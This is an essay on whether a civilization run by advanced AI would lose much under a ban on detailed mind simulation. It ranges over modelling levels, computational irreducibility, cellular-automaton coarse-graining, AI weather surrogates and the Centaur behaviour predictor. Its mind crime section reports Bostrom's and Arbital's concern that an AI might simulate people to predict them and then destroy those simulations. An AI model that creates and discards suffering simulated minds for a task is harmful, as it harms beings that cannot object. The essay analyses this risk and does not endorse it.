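# The usefulness of detailed mind simulation to an expanding AI-run civilization

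## The proposed ban and the levels of detail at which a mind can be modelled

Detailed mind simulation means running a computation that reproduces the inner workings of a particular or possible mind step by step, closely enough that the computation might itself be a mind. Nobody can yet do this for a human being, but several writers on the long-term future expect that a civilization run by advanced AI and powered by many stars could do it on an enormous scale and would have practical reasons to. It might want to predict what people will do, learn how minds work, or rehearse a conflict before entering it. Some of the simulated minds could suffer, so people who care above all about preventing suffering have reason to limit such simulations. Since they are unlikely to control the future by themselves, they would have to bargain for the limits.

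### The bargain

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2011) estimated a chance of about 70% that space colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving happiness out of the calculation. He nonetheless advised people who share his priority of reducing suffering not to try to stop it. He reasoned that somebody will go on developing the technology, and that those who do will come to hold most of the world's power. He thought outright opposition had a tiny chance of complete success, whereas offering to drop the opposition in return for safeguards had a better chance of securing an appreciable part of what suffering reducers want. He wanted them to keep a say in several matters, including the creation of suffering simulations.

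Under growth-oriented values, a future is better the more resources go to good or chosen uses, so expansion matters greatly and an idle star system is a loss. Suffering-focused values give priority to preventing suffering over creating other goods. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) lists some of the parties who might want the cosmos, including egoists who would run happy simulations of themselves, "fun theorists" who would create minds facing ever harder challenges, and admirers of complexity. Negative utilitarians, who aim to reduce suffering, need some computing power to work out how to do it but have no wish to fill space with anything. The two sides can both gain by trading, because one wants space and the other wants to prevent certain uses of it. Tomasik illustrates this with two evenly matched factions that each value total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Fighting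 has an expected value of 50 for each, but if each gives up what it minds losing least, a settlement can guarantee both 60.

A simulation ban, an agreed rule against running detailed simulations of minds or of minds that would suffer, is one definite shape the safeguards could take. Tomasik drafted no such rule. The nearest thing in his essays is a trade in which other factions want to run learning algorithms that happen to contain suffering, and negative utilitarians pay them to use alternatives that do not suffer, "even if they're slightly costlier". The payment would come in stars and planets that the negative utilitarians might otherwise have controlled. (Such algorithms need not simulate anybody, so a simulation ban might well leave them alone, but the form of the trade carries over.)

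This trade depends almost entirely on the word "slightly", which is an assumption in the essay, not an estimate. If a civilization can predict, experiment, plan and negotiate almost as well without detailed simulations, a ban is a small concession, and parties who care about growth should grant it readily. If it cannot, the suffering reducers would have to give up a great deal in return, or there would be no deal. Some growth-oriented parties also want simulated minds for their own sake, which gives them a reason to resist a ban even if the minds are not useful.

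### What a civilization would lose

The great value of prediction does not settle the matter. A civilization that could foresee nothing would be helpless, but a ban on detailed simulation leaves it every other means of foresight. Call any permitted method that does the work of a banned simulation a substitute: a model that lumps fine detail together, a program trained on past behaviour, a theory, a proof, plain observation. The instrumental value of detailed simulation, for a given use, is then

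V(detailed simulation) − V(best substitute),

where each V is what the civilization achieves by that route after paying for the computing.

Take a person deciding whether to accept an offer. Ines, an engineer, has the offer of a post in another city, and a planner must choose whether to hold it open for her. If she accepts, the post yields 100 units of value, and if the planner holds it and she refuses, it yields nothing. A second candidate would certainly accept and would yield 60, but will not wait. Half the people in Ines's position accept such offers. (All these figures are invented.)

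Without more information, the planner takes the second candidate, which yields 60 units, because holding the post for Ines yields only 50 on average. Now suppose a predictor that uses little compute is right nine times in ten. When it forecasts that Ines will accept, holding the post yields 90 on average. When it forecasts a refusal, the planner takes the second candidate and gets 60. Each forecast comes up half the time, so the average is 75. If a detailed simulation of Ines is right 95 times in 100, the average rises to 77.5. Prediction is therefore worth up to 17.5 units here, but the simulation adds only 2.5 of them. If running the simulation uses resources worth over 2.5 units more than those the predictor uses, the planner loses nothing from the ban, because a sensible planner would not have run the simulation anyway.

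The gap can be much larger. With a predictor that is right only 65 times in 100, the planner averages 62.5, and the simulation is worth 15 units more. The loss from a ban therefore has to be estimated separately for each use, and a ban might allow exceptions where the loss is greatest. Tomasik imagines a compromise of this kind, in which a company may use a painful training method only after showing an ethics committee a clear need.

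### Five levels of detail

Whether a good substitute exists depends on how much of Ines one has to model to get the answer.

The coarsest model uses population statistics, drawn from records of how thousands of people of Ines's age, trade and family circumstances answered comparable offers. It calculates the proportion who accepted, or uses a regression to adjust that proportion for each trait. The result is a single probability, the same for everyone who shares her recorded traits, so nothing in the model represents Ines as an individual.

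A behavioural predictor also uses Ines's own record, perhaps her past job changes, messages and purchases, along with the behaviour of very many other people. Training adjusts its parameters so that its outputs match past choices. Language models are the most familiar example. The predictor gives a probability that Ines accepts, and possibly the wording of her reply. Its internal workings don't need to correspond to anything in her head, but they might.

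A model of beliefs and goals starts from an estimate of what Ines thinks is true (the job is secure, her mother will not move) and how much she cares about each thing. It computes how good each option looks by her lights and turns the comparison into a choice. A common formula for the last step is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U₁ − U₀))),

where U₁ and U₀ are the values she attaches to accepting and refusing, and β measures how consistently she acts on them. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and at very high β she always takes the better option. With β = 1 and a difference of 1 in favour of the job, she accepts about 73 times in 100. Besides the forecast, the model supplies a reason for it, and answers to questions about offers nobody has made: raise the salary, and U₁ goes up.

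A neuron-level emulation of Ines needs a map of her brain showing which neurons connect to which, how strongly, what kind of cell each one is, and what state each is in when the letter arrives. At every small time step, the program adds up the signals reaching each neuron, works out whether it fires, and passes the result on. The output is the activity of every neuron, including the ones that move her hand to sign, and the program reaches her answer only by simulating her reading and hesitation. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of this kind for a fly, with 172,433 neurons wired as in one animal. Simulated sugar made a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at 1.9 spikes a second, and adding a strong bitter signal brought the rate down to 0.02. Nobody had fitted the network to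 records of what flies do. At human scale, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer, but they generated the connections from MRI data, so the network does not hold the individual synapses of any actual person.

At the detailed end, a molecular simulation starts from the type, position and velocity of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in Ines's brain. It computes their interactions about 10¹⁵ times per simulated second, and produces the brain's whole chemistry as well as her answer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimate that this would take 10⁴³ operations a second, against 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons. They distinguish eleven levels of detail, and five lie between these two, including models that track electrical currents across cell membranes (10²²) and models that track protein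 concentrations (10²⁶). In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, the experts' consensus was that emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry of cell metabolism, well short of single molecules.

Modelling a mind in finer detail helps only if that detail affects the answer to the question being asked. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for cases where processes of very different size or speed are uncoupled, so that one can predict large-scale behaviour without tracking small-scale detail. This is possible for lasers and for computers, whose logic operations one can follow while ignoring the fine behaviour of the currents, but not for fluid turbulence. Whether it is possible for brains is unsettled. Sandberg and Bostrom note that stimulating individual neurons can sway an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances do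 sometimes grow into different behaviour. *ApproxBrain* (2026) attempts to chart how much of a wiring diagram one must keep to get a given computation at a given accuracy, but its results hold only within a model and do not show how much an animal needs.

### Simulation and emulation

The models at the first three levels, which cover populations, behaviour, and beliefs and goals, aim to predict Ines's answer by any method that works. The neuron-level and molecular models predict it by reproducing the process in her brain that leads to it. Sandberg and Bostrom call the first kind of model a simulation and the second an emulation, and define the two formally. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output, where x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, whose states X follow a rule F, simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs,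 it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the states of one system are translated into the states of the other.

Read strictly, even the test for simulation rules out every model of a chaotic system, because small initial differences grow until the model's outputs no longer match the system's. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

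*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

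This matters for Ines only if her answer depends on something that left no trace in the record. If she is weighing salary against rent, a behavioural predictor has plenty of evidence. If she decides because of a promise to her father that she never mentioned to anyone, the emulation includes that promise but the predictor has no record of it. The diary example doesn't show how often such cases occur. It also understates what a predictor can use, since the records of millions of other people are available too, and some of them made similar promises.

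The word "simulation" could mislead anyone drafting a ban, because a ban on detailed mind simulation would permit most of what Zanichelli and colleagues call simulation. A detailed mind simulation is closer to what they call emulation, though it could model a mind that nobody has ever had instead of copying an actual brain. The border between the two categories is also blurred, because Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven separate scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included and the variety of cell types, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

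### Mind crime

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, introduced the term mind crime for harm that an AI does to minds that exist only within its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for a reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology, then quickly destroys them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that protective rules may have to cover harms that occur "entirely within the private thought of AIs".

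According to Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI safe, an AI could harm simulated people without malice, simply because it is under pressure to predict well. Arbital's introductory page uses an airplane as an analogy. A rough model has the plane's approximate shape, mass and engine power. A model good enough for engineers has to include the flow of air over the wings and the forces on the fan blades, and the finer the predictions become, the more the computation resembles a detailed simulation of the plane in flight. If the same holds for people, the best predictor of Ines may be a computation that resembles Ines thinking. That computation could be a different person, with experiences unlike hers, and the harm would be what happened to that person. There could also be more models than people, since an AI might run through thousands of possible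 Ineses before making her one offer.

A fair reply, much of which Arbital concedes, is that an AI capable of modelling people in detail could usually also avoid brute force. It could compute with probabilities over the many ways Ines might be and never represent one complete person. But such an efficient model may still contain enough person-like computation to matter, because, on Arbital's view, a mind almost certainly does not require detail down to the neurons. That is a conjecture about systems nobody has built, and it leaves open where minds begin.

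How much a civilization would lose under a ban depends on the level of detail at which the ban applies. If it covers only neuron-level emulation and anything finer, the civilization can still use very rich models of beliefs and goals, which might serve almost as well. If the drafters fear that those models are minds too and extend the ban to them, the best remaining substitute is a behavioural predictor or something cruder, and the civilization loses more.

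### The uses at stake

Five uses seem most important. One is predicting people, as in the example of Ines, but for everyone whose choices a civilization has to take into account. Another is studying minds. Sandberg and Bostrom saw emulations as an ideal test bed for neuroscience, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention clinicians who would like to test treatments faster than trials in living patients allow. A third is planning. Tomasik imagines AIs at war using a much improved Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations of a game to find a good move. He thinks the battles would have to be simulated in fine detail to be accurate. He expects something better to replace tree search, but doubts that planning will ever do without simulations of some sort.

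Less obviously, simulation could help agents trust each other. An agent that could run a copy of another's decision-making might find out in advance whether the other would keep an agreement. Finally, a civilization may want to learn about others it has never met. Tomasik gives the example of a superintelligence that simulates evolution on vast numbers of planets of many kinds to estimate what sorts of extraterrestrials exist. Simulations of nature on that scale could include many copies of wild animals, most of which would die in pain soon after birth.

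## When a process can be predicted without running it

A ban would be a small loss wherever a shorter calculation gives the same answer as a detailed simulation. For example, a formula gives the position of a falling stone after ten seconds, so nobody has to calculate the seconds in between. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no such formula. He called them computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after a million steps requires running the million steps or doing another computation of equivalent length. He thought such processes were common in nature, and that this explained why physicists have so much trouble with complex systems. If Ines's brain is computationally irreducible, a planner who wants to predict her answer to the job offer apparently has to simulate her brain step by step.

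### The worst case

Wolfram relied on numerical experiments and had no general proof, and his definition of irreducibility is loose. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that running times on different kinds of machine are hard to compare, and that Wolfram allowed irreducible systems some limited shortcuts.

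Complexity theory, the study of how many steps it takes to solve problems, has a firmer result. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that for any reasonable time limit, some yes-or-no problems can be solved by a program within that limit but not by any program in substantially less time.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a general shortcut P could take the code of any program and work out its yes-or-no answer in far less time than the program itself needs. We could then write a program D that runs P on D's own code and gives the opposite of the answer P predicts. Because P is fast, D finishes within the time limit, and P's prediction about D is wrong, so no such P exists.

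This rules out a single shortcut that works for every program, but the planner needs one only for Ines. D defeats P because it contains P and does the reverse of whatever P outputs, whereas Ines contains no copy of the planner's predictor. She might refuse out of spite if she heard that somebody had forecast her acceptance, but the planner need not tell her. The theorem also concerns methods that are always right, while the planner would be happy with 95 correct forecasts in 100. A natural process can also take far more steps than are needed to work out its result. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a molecular simulation needs about 10²⁵ times as many operations as a network of spiking neurons. If the network is enough to get Ines's answer, nearly all the molecular work is unnecessary.

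A different argument is about typical systems instead of the worst one. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, cite a result from algorithmic information theory that, roughly, a system drawn at random from all possible systems is irreducible with probability 1. But a brain is not a random draw, since the same few physical laws hold in every part of it and each part interacts mostly with its neighbours. In systems simple enough to search exhaustively, Israeli and Goldenfeld measured how much this kind of structure helps.

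### Rule 146 and rule 128

The simplest cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise, and the resulting pattern looks random. Rule 128 produces a much simpler pattern. A cell becomes 1 only if the three cells are 111, so every run of 1s shrinks from both ends until it is gone.

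To coarse-grain a rule A, one groups the cells into blocks of N and picks a projection P, which replaces each block with a single coarse cell. Then one looks for a rule B on the coarse cells that satisfies

P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x,

where Aᴺ means N steps of A. On the left, one runs the fine process and then coarsens the result. On the right, one coarsens the starting row and then runs B for one step. If the two always agree, they also agree after every later coarse step, and anyone who wants only the coarse row can stop computing the fine one.

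For rule 146, Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and a projection that turns 111 into 1 and every other block into 0. The matching rule B is rule 128. Here is rule 146 running for three steps on a row of nine cells. Dots mark cells whose values depend on cells outside the row.

| Step | Left block | Middle block | Right block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 | · 1 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 · |
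| 2 | · · 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 · · |
| 3 | · · · | 0 1 0 | · · · |

The middle block ends as 010, which coarsens to 0. Coarsening the three starting blocks first gives 0, 1, 0, and rule 128 then turns the middle cell into 0 as well.

The agreement in this example holds for all 512 possible rows of nine cells. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only from 111, 100 or 001, and three 1s side by side can only come from five 1s side by side. If the first of the three came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third from 010 or 011, which both give 0. If the first came from 001, the second would come from 010 or 011 and would already be 0. By the same argument, five 1s can only come from seven, and seven from nine. So the middle block is 111 after three steps exactly when all nine cells started as 1, and rule 128 gives the same result for the coarse cells.

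One coarse step on one cell replaces three fine steps on three cells, which cuts the work to a ninth. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 after t steps exactly when it and its t neighbours on each side all started as 1. This formula gives the coarse state after a million steps without running the automaton.

### How often this works

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including many that look random. They failed on the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants under swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They suspected that they lacked the computing power, but could not rule out a deeper obstacle. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for every reduction of one of the 256 rules to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new reductions, but none for those 16 rules, and left the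 question open.

Structure matters a great deal. Using blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce about a third of the 256 rules. When they drew rules at random from all the possible rules with four states per cell, they could reduce about one in 16 million.

A shortcut can exist and still take a great deal of computation to find. Song and Grochow calculate that the older brute-force search, at a millisecond per step, would have needed about 10²⁷ years to handle blocks of seven cells. Their own method does it on a laptop. A civilization looking for a coarse model of minds would face a similar search in a vastly larger space, and the computation used in that search must be counted as part of what the model requires.

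The count of 240 also overstates how useful the method is, since some of the reductions give almost no information. Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Yet it reduces to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step and stays there. The reduction works because the pattern 01010 can occur only in rule 110's starting row. If one projects 01010 to 1 and every other block of five cells to 0, the coarse row is all 0s from the first step on. This forecast is always correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the result of the computation.

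### Irrelevant and relevant detail

Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of information, one of which is detail that is irrelevant to the process itself. Under cellular automaton rule 146, for example, some pairs of six-cell blocks differ at the start, but the difference disappears after a few steps, so merging them loses nothing that matters later. Such merging doesn't save much. With blocks of eleven cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 652 of the 2,048 possible blocks, about a third.

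The reduction to rule 128 saves far more because it throws away relevant detail. In the row above, changing the right-hand block from 010 to 000 leaves the coarse forecast the same, since both blocks coarsen to 0, but the middle block then ends as 000 instead of 010. In a long row, a change like this can keep altering the fine pattern without limit in space or time, without ever changing the coarse row. Such detail is redundant only to someone who wants to predict just the coarse row.

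Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is partly subjective, because the system determines which reductions are valid but the observer chooses among them according to interest. Sornette and Osorio give the example of air in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. That law gives the pressure with almost no computing, but it does not help predict where one molecule will be in an hour.

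### Do minds have coarse answers?

A model of beliefs and goals is a projection of this kind. It merges all the states of Ines's brain in which she thinks the job is secure, knows that her mother will not move, and cares about each to a given degree. For the reduction to be exact, any two brain states that the model merges would have to lead to the same later beliefs and the same answer. That is surely false, because she may be tired in one state and rested in the other, which could change her answer.

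A planner doesn't need an exact model, however, and can use one that is right most of the time. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exactness because cells that hold only whole numbers leave no natural room for small errors. But an approximate model's errors feed into its next step, so a coarse model might do well at predicting whether Ines signs this week but badly at predicting where she will be living in ten years.

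The automata give some reason for optimism about predicting minds. A process can be irreducible as a whole even though the part someone cares about is simple to predict. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) describes an automaton whose cells each hold a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. In general, finding the letters requires a full run, but a formula gives the digits. Ines's decision could likewise be predictable without a full run, even if her stream of thought is not.

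Nothing guarantees this, though. In that automaton, one can see by inspection which part is simple, and the experimenters were free to pick whichever coarse question took little computation to answer. A planner has to answer the questions its plans depend on. Predicting how many of the thousand engineers will accept looks like predicting a gas's pressure, but predicting which sentence in the letter will make a particular engineer hesitate may be more like predicting the path of one molecule. That some questions about minds take little computation to answer is therefore no evidence that the valuable ones do. Finding out requires trying to predict people and seeing how well the coarse models do.

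### Why detail may not buy accuracy

Suppose Ines's answer does depend on fine detail. A detailed simulation then helps only if the planner can measure that detail in her brain. The planner must guess the rest, and in a chaotic system the guesses matter more the further ahead one looks. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three days.

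Weather is harder to predict than this, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends forecasts by less than the one before, and the usual estimate puts the limit of useful day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges this estimate by using machine learning to adjust the starting states, which gave skilful forecasts of past weather to at least 33 days. Starting states that good therefore exist, at least for the AI model used, but a forecaster would have to find them before the weather happened. The same states gave smaller gains in a second model, which suggests that part of the adjustment made up for flaws in the first.

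Forecasters respond to unmeasured states by running many variants. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, explain that small uncertainties in the starting state grow into a range of plausible futures, so a good forecast is a set of them with probabilities attached. For Ines the calculation would be

P(accept | m) = Σₛ P(s | m) · P(accept | s),

where m is everything the planner has measured and s runs over the brain states consistent with it. A perfect emulation supplies P(accept | s) for each state. It does nothing to narrow down s.

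If the planner draws 1,000 possible Ineses at random, runs them all, and 700 accept, the forecast is 70%, with a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points. Halving that error takes 4,000 runs. If the planner must name one outcome, "accept" is the best choice, but it will be wrong three times in ten however good the emulation is. A predictor that uses little compute and outputs 70% without running any emulation does exactly as well. The emulation is worth running only if that predictor would have given a different figure, perhaps because nobody like Ines has ever received such an offer and there are no records to learn from.

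Noise inside the brain also limits prediction, since random events during a decision can't be measured beforehand. This is awkward for a ban on detailed simulation, because uncertainty makes each run less useful but gives a careful forecaster reason to want more runs, each of which might be a mind.

### Unlimited computing

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that, with infinite computing power, the best models of human beings would almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of them. With unlimited computing power, there is no reason to approximate, and the most accurate forecast runs every brain state that fits the evidence and weights the results. But he also grants that efficient models can work with probabilities instead of complete people.

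The two statements are consistent, because one describes what is most accurate regardless of how much computing it takes, and the other describes what is sensible when computing uses scarce resources. In an invented case, Ines will accept any salary above some minimum. The planner thinks the minimum is normally distributed, with a mean of about 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and offers 55. To estimate the chance that she accepts, one could draw a thousand minimums at random and count how many fall below 55. One could also look up the normal distribution and read off 84%, which accounts for every possible minimum without representing any particular version of Ines.

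But the lookup works only because the model has a single uncertain quantity with a known distribution. Nobody has a formula for the combined uncertainty of 86 billion interacting neurons, and the usual method in such cases is to sample. An efficient predictor can sample from a simpler model, as weather forecasters do when they run many variants of a coarse model. An efficient predictor of Ines might likewise run a thousand variants of a rich model of her beliefs and moods. Whether each variant would be a mind depends on where minds begin, which is unsettled.

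How much Yudkowsky's claim matters therefore depends on how close a real civilization comes to having unlimited computing power. One powered by many stars would have an enormous supply, but if it valued growth it would also have other uses for that computing, so brute-force simulation would still have to be more useful than the alternatives. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody knows how close to that limit an AI would have to be before it started simulating people.

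### Replacing a simulation with a surrogate

Weather forecasting has already gone through a change of the kind a ban would require. For decades the leading forecasts came from detailed simulation, in which supercomputers solved the equations of fluid motion and heat for the whole atmosphere. The new AI models are largely surrogates, which are fast models that researchers fit to the results of a slower simulation or experiment and then use in its place. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a paper on its hurricane model in *Nature*. The company reports in *WeatherNext* (2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models, a gain it equates to about a decade of normal progress. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can look at 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

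The US National Hurricane Center has used DeepMind's model since 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report from November, quotes the centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, who ranks the model among the centre's best aids for forecasting a storm's path and strength. He adds that individual models can vary widely from one run to the next, so specialists still have to judge and blend them. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast a path towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

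FGN, the DeepMind network behind these forecasts, has also predicted storm paths well in outside tests on many storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared it with the leading physics-based system, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs. FGN gave better position forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It did worse on peak winds, which it tended to underestimate, while the physics-based system stayed within about 10% of the reference values.

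A surrogate could also fail in conditions unlike those in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues describe an earlier 2026 assessment in which AI weather models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and did so by more when the record was broken by a wider margin. They argue that the test was unfair to models that output a single average forecast, because even a perfect average looks too moderate when checked only on days that turned out extreme. In their own test, AI models that output a range of possible outcomes beat the physics-based system on record heat and cold at almost every forecast length. The models' advantage on wind faded for the most extreme records and the longest forecasts.

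The surrogates may owe some of their accuracy to leaving detail out. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained AI models on a small chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times better than models given the full data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a coarse model learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without taking on the rapid growth of their errors. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather forecaster. The version that advances a day at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the one that advances an hour at a time for 2.0. The hourly version has to be applied 24 times as often, so some of the loss may come from its own errors accumulating. Physics-based models generally improve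 with finer resolution, though with diminishing returns, so this finding about surrogates does not carry over to simulations.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that coarse AI models struggle with unprecedented storms partly because they leave out small-scale physics. They expect this omission to matter most in long-term climate projection.

### Where the training data come from

These surrogates all learned partly from physics-based simulation. Their main training set, ERA5, is a reconstruction of several decades of global weather, made by feeding observations into a physics-based model that fills in whatever the instruments missed. Brown notes that physics-based models also built the baseline used to train the hurricane models. A surrogate can inherit the errors of the simulation it replaces. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI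 models' storms resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on starting states from a better physics-based system. Even after training, several of the models still take the starting state for each forecast from a physics-based system.

A surrogate for detailed simulation may need some detailed runs first, but these can be few compared with the questions it later answers. If fitting the surrogate takes n detailed runs, each using C units of compute, and each later use takes c units, then answering N questions takes nC + Nc units instead of NC. With 10,000 training runs and a billion questions (both invented figures), a civilization would make one detailed run for every 100,000 it would need to simulate every case. In weather forecasting, competing groups have trained a whole generation of models on a single reconstruction of past weather.

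Simulating the atmosphere harms nobody, but training a surrogate for minds could require the simulations that the ban forbids. A total ban would then rule out the surrogate too, while a ban that allowed a fixed number of supervised runs might lose very little of the benefit. How often the problem would arise depends on what the surrogate has to predict. Living people leave an enormous number of records of their choices, and a model of choices can learn from those directly. They leave far fewer records of what went on inside their heads, so a civilization might need detailed runs to fill those gaps, as the physics-based model does for weather.

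## Predicting people without simulating their brains

Psychologists, pollsters and employers have recorded many millions of human choices. If behavioural predictors trained on those records already forecast people about as well as anything could, a civilization that wants to know what people will do would lose little from a ban on detailed simulation. If they fall short, the reason matters, because some of the obstacles to behavioural prediction would also limit a detailed simulation.

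### Centaur

One of the most general predictors is Centaur, a language model trained to forecast what participants do in psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). The researchers assembled Psych-101, which covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, and games in which players learn by trial and error which slot machine pays best. They rewrote each participant's session as plain text, with the instructions, what the participant saw, and every response in order.

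They then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They left those parameters alone and added 0.15% as many new ones, which they tuned to make the model give higher probabilities to people's responses. Mistakes in predicting the rest of the text didn't count. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The usual score for such a model is the negative log-likelihood. Before each choice the model gives every option a probability, and its score for that choice is

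NLL = −ln p(the option the person chose).

The scores are then averaged, and lower is better. If a predictor gives Ines a 90% chance of accepting, it scores 0.11 if she accepts and 2.30 if she refuses, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized. Giving each of two options a 50% chance always scores 0.69.

Even a perfect predictor can't score zero on people who answer inconsistently. If Ines would accept in 70 out of 100 repetitions of exactly the same situation, the best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 0.61 on average. This best reachable score is called the noise ceiling, although here it is a floor because lower scores are better.

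Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants from training. Centaur scored 0.44 on their choices, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of experiment. A score of 0.44 means a model typically gave a 64% probability to the option the person chose, and 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

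Centaur also did well in some situations that Psych-101 lacked. When a familiar game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, it scored 0.51 and the specialized model 0.61. No slot-machine game in the training data had three options, but Centaur scored 0.42 on one that did. The specialized model, fitted to the most similar two-option game, scored 0.98, not much better than random guessing, which scored 1.10.

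### Familiar and new situations

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, asked whether such a predictor needs 70 billion parameters. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, using the same split of training and test participants. They averaged scores over 38 tasks instead of over single choices, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Centaur's 0.44. On their scale, a reproduction of Centaur scores 0.524.

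Model size hardly mattered for predicting participants in familiar experiments. The eight most comparable models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537. Training on choices improved the smallest model's score from 0.731 to 0.528, about ten times the gain from then moving to a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family. Matching the 70-billion-parameter model took a model with 8 billion parameters when training could add the fewest new parameters, but one with only 0.6 billion when training could add more. More data of the same kind helped less and less, with successive doublings improving the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

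On 18 experiments from outside the training set, however, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest in each family was clearly the best. A 14-billion-parameter model with no training on choices scored 0.869, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat it. So in a new situation, a planner would usually have done better with a large general model than with a smaller one trained on ten million choices. In the *Centaur* preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) had already noticed that a version with 8 billion parameters did less well on unfamiliar experiments.

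Opinion surveys show the same pattern. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model small enough to run on a laptop competed with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's large models, at forecasting how groups of Europeans answer. On kinds of survey it had trained on, about 6% of its forecast answers fell in the wrong place, the same as for the large models. On new questions the figures were 4.7% for the small model and 3.7% and 3.3% for the large ones. (The new questions seem to have been easier for everybody.)

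In familiar situations, predicting people with a language model takes far less computing than simulating their brains. By the usual rule of thumb, a language model does two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it reads. A model with 0.6 billion parameters therefore needs about 5 × 10¹² operations to read a typical session in Psych-101, which is about 4,200 tokens long. Simulating one second of a participant's thinking with a network of spiking neurons would take 200,000 times as many, using Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second.

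### Does the predictor read the situation?

A predictor could score well by extrapolating habits. Someone who has chosen the safe gamble nine times will probably choose it a tenth time, and a model can predict that without any information about the gamble. Such a model would be useless for Ines once an offer differed from earlier ones. Groups critical of Centaur reported that it kept much of its accuracy when they removed everything except past choices, but each group checked only four experiments.

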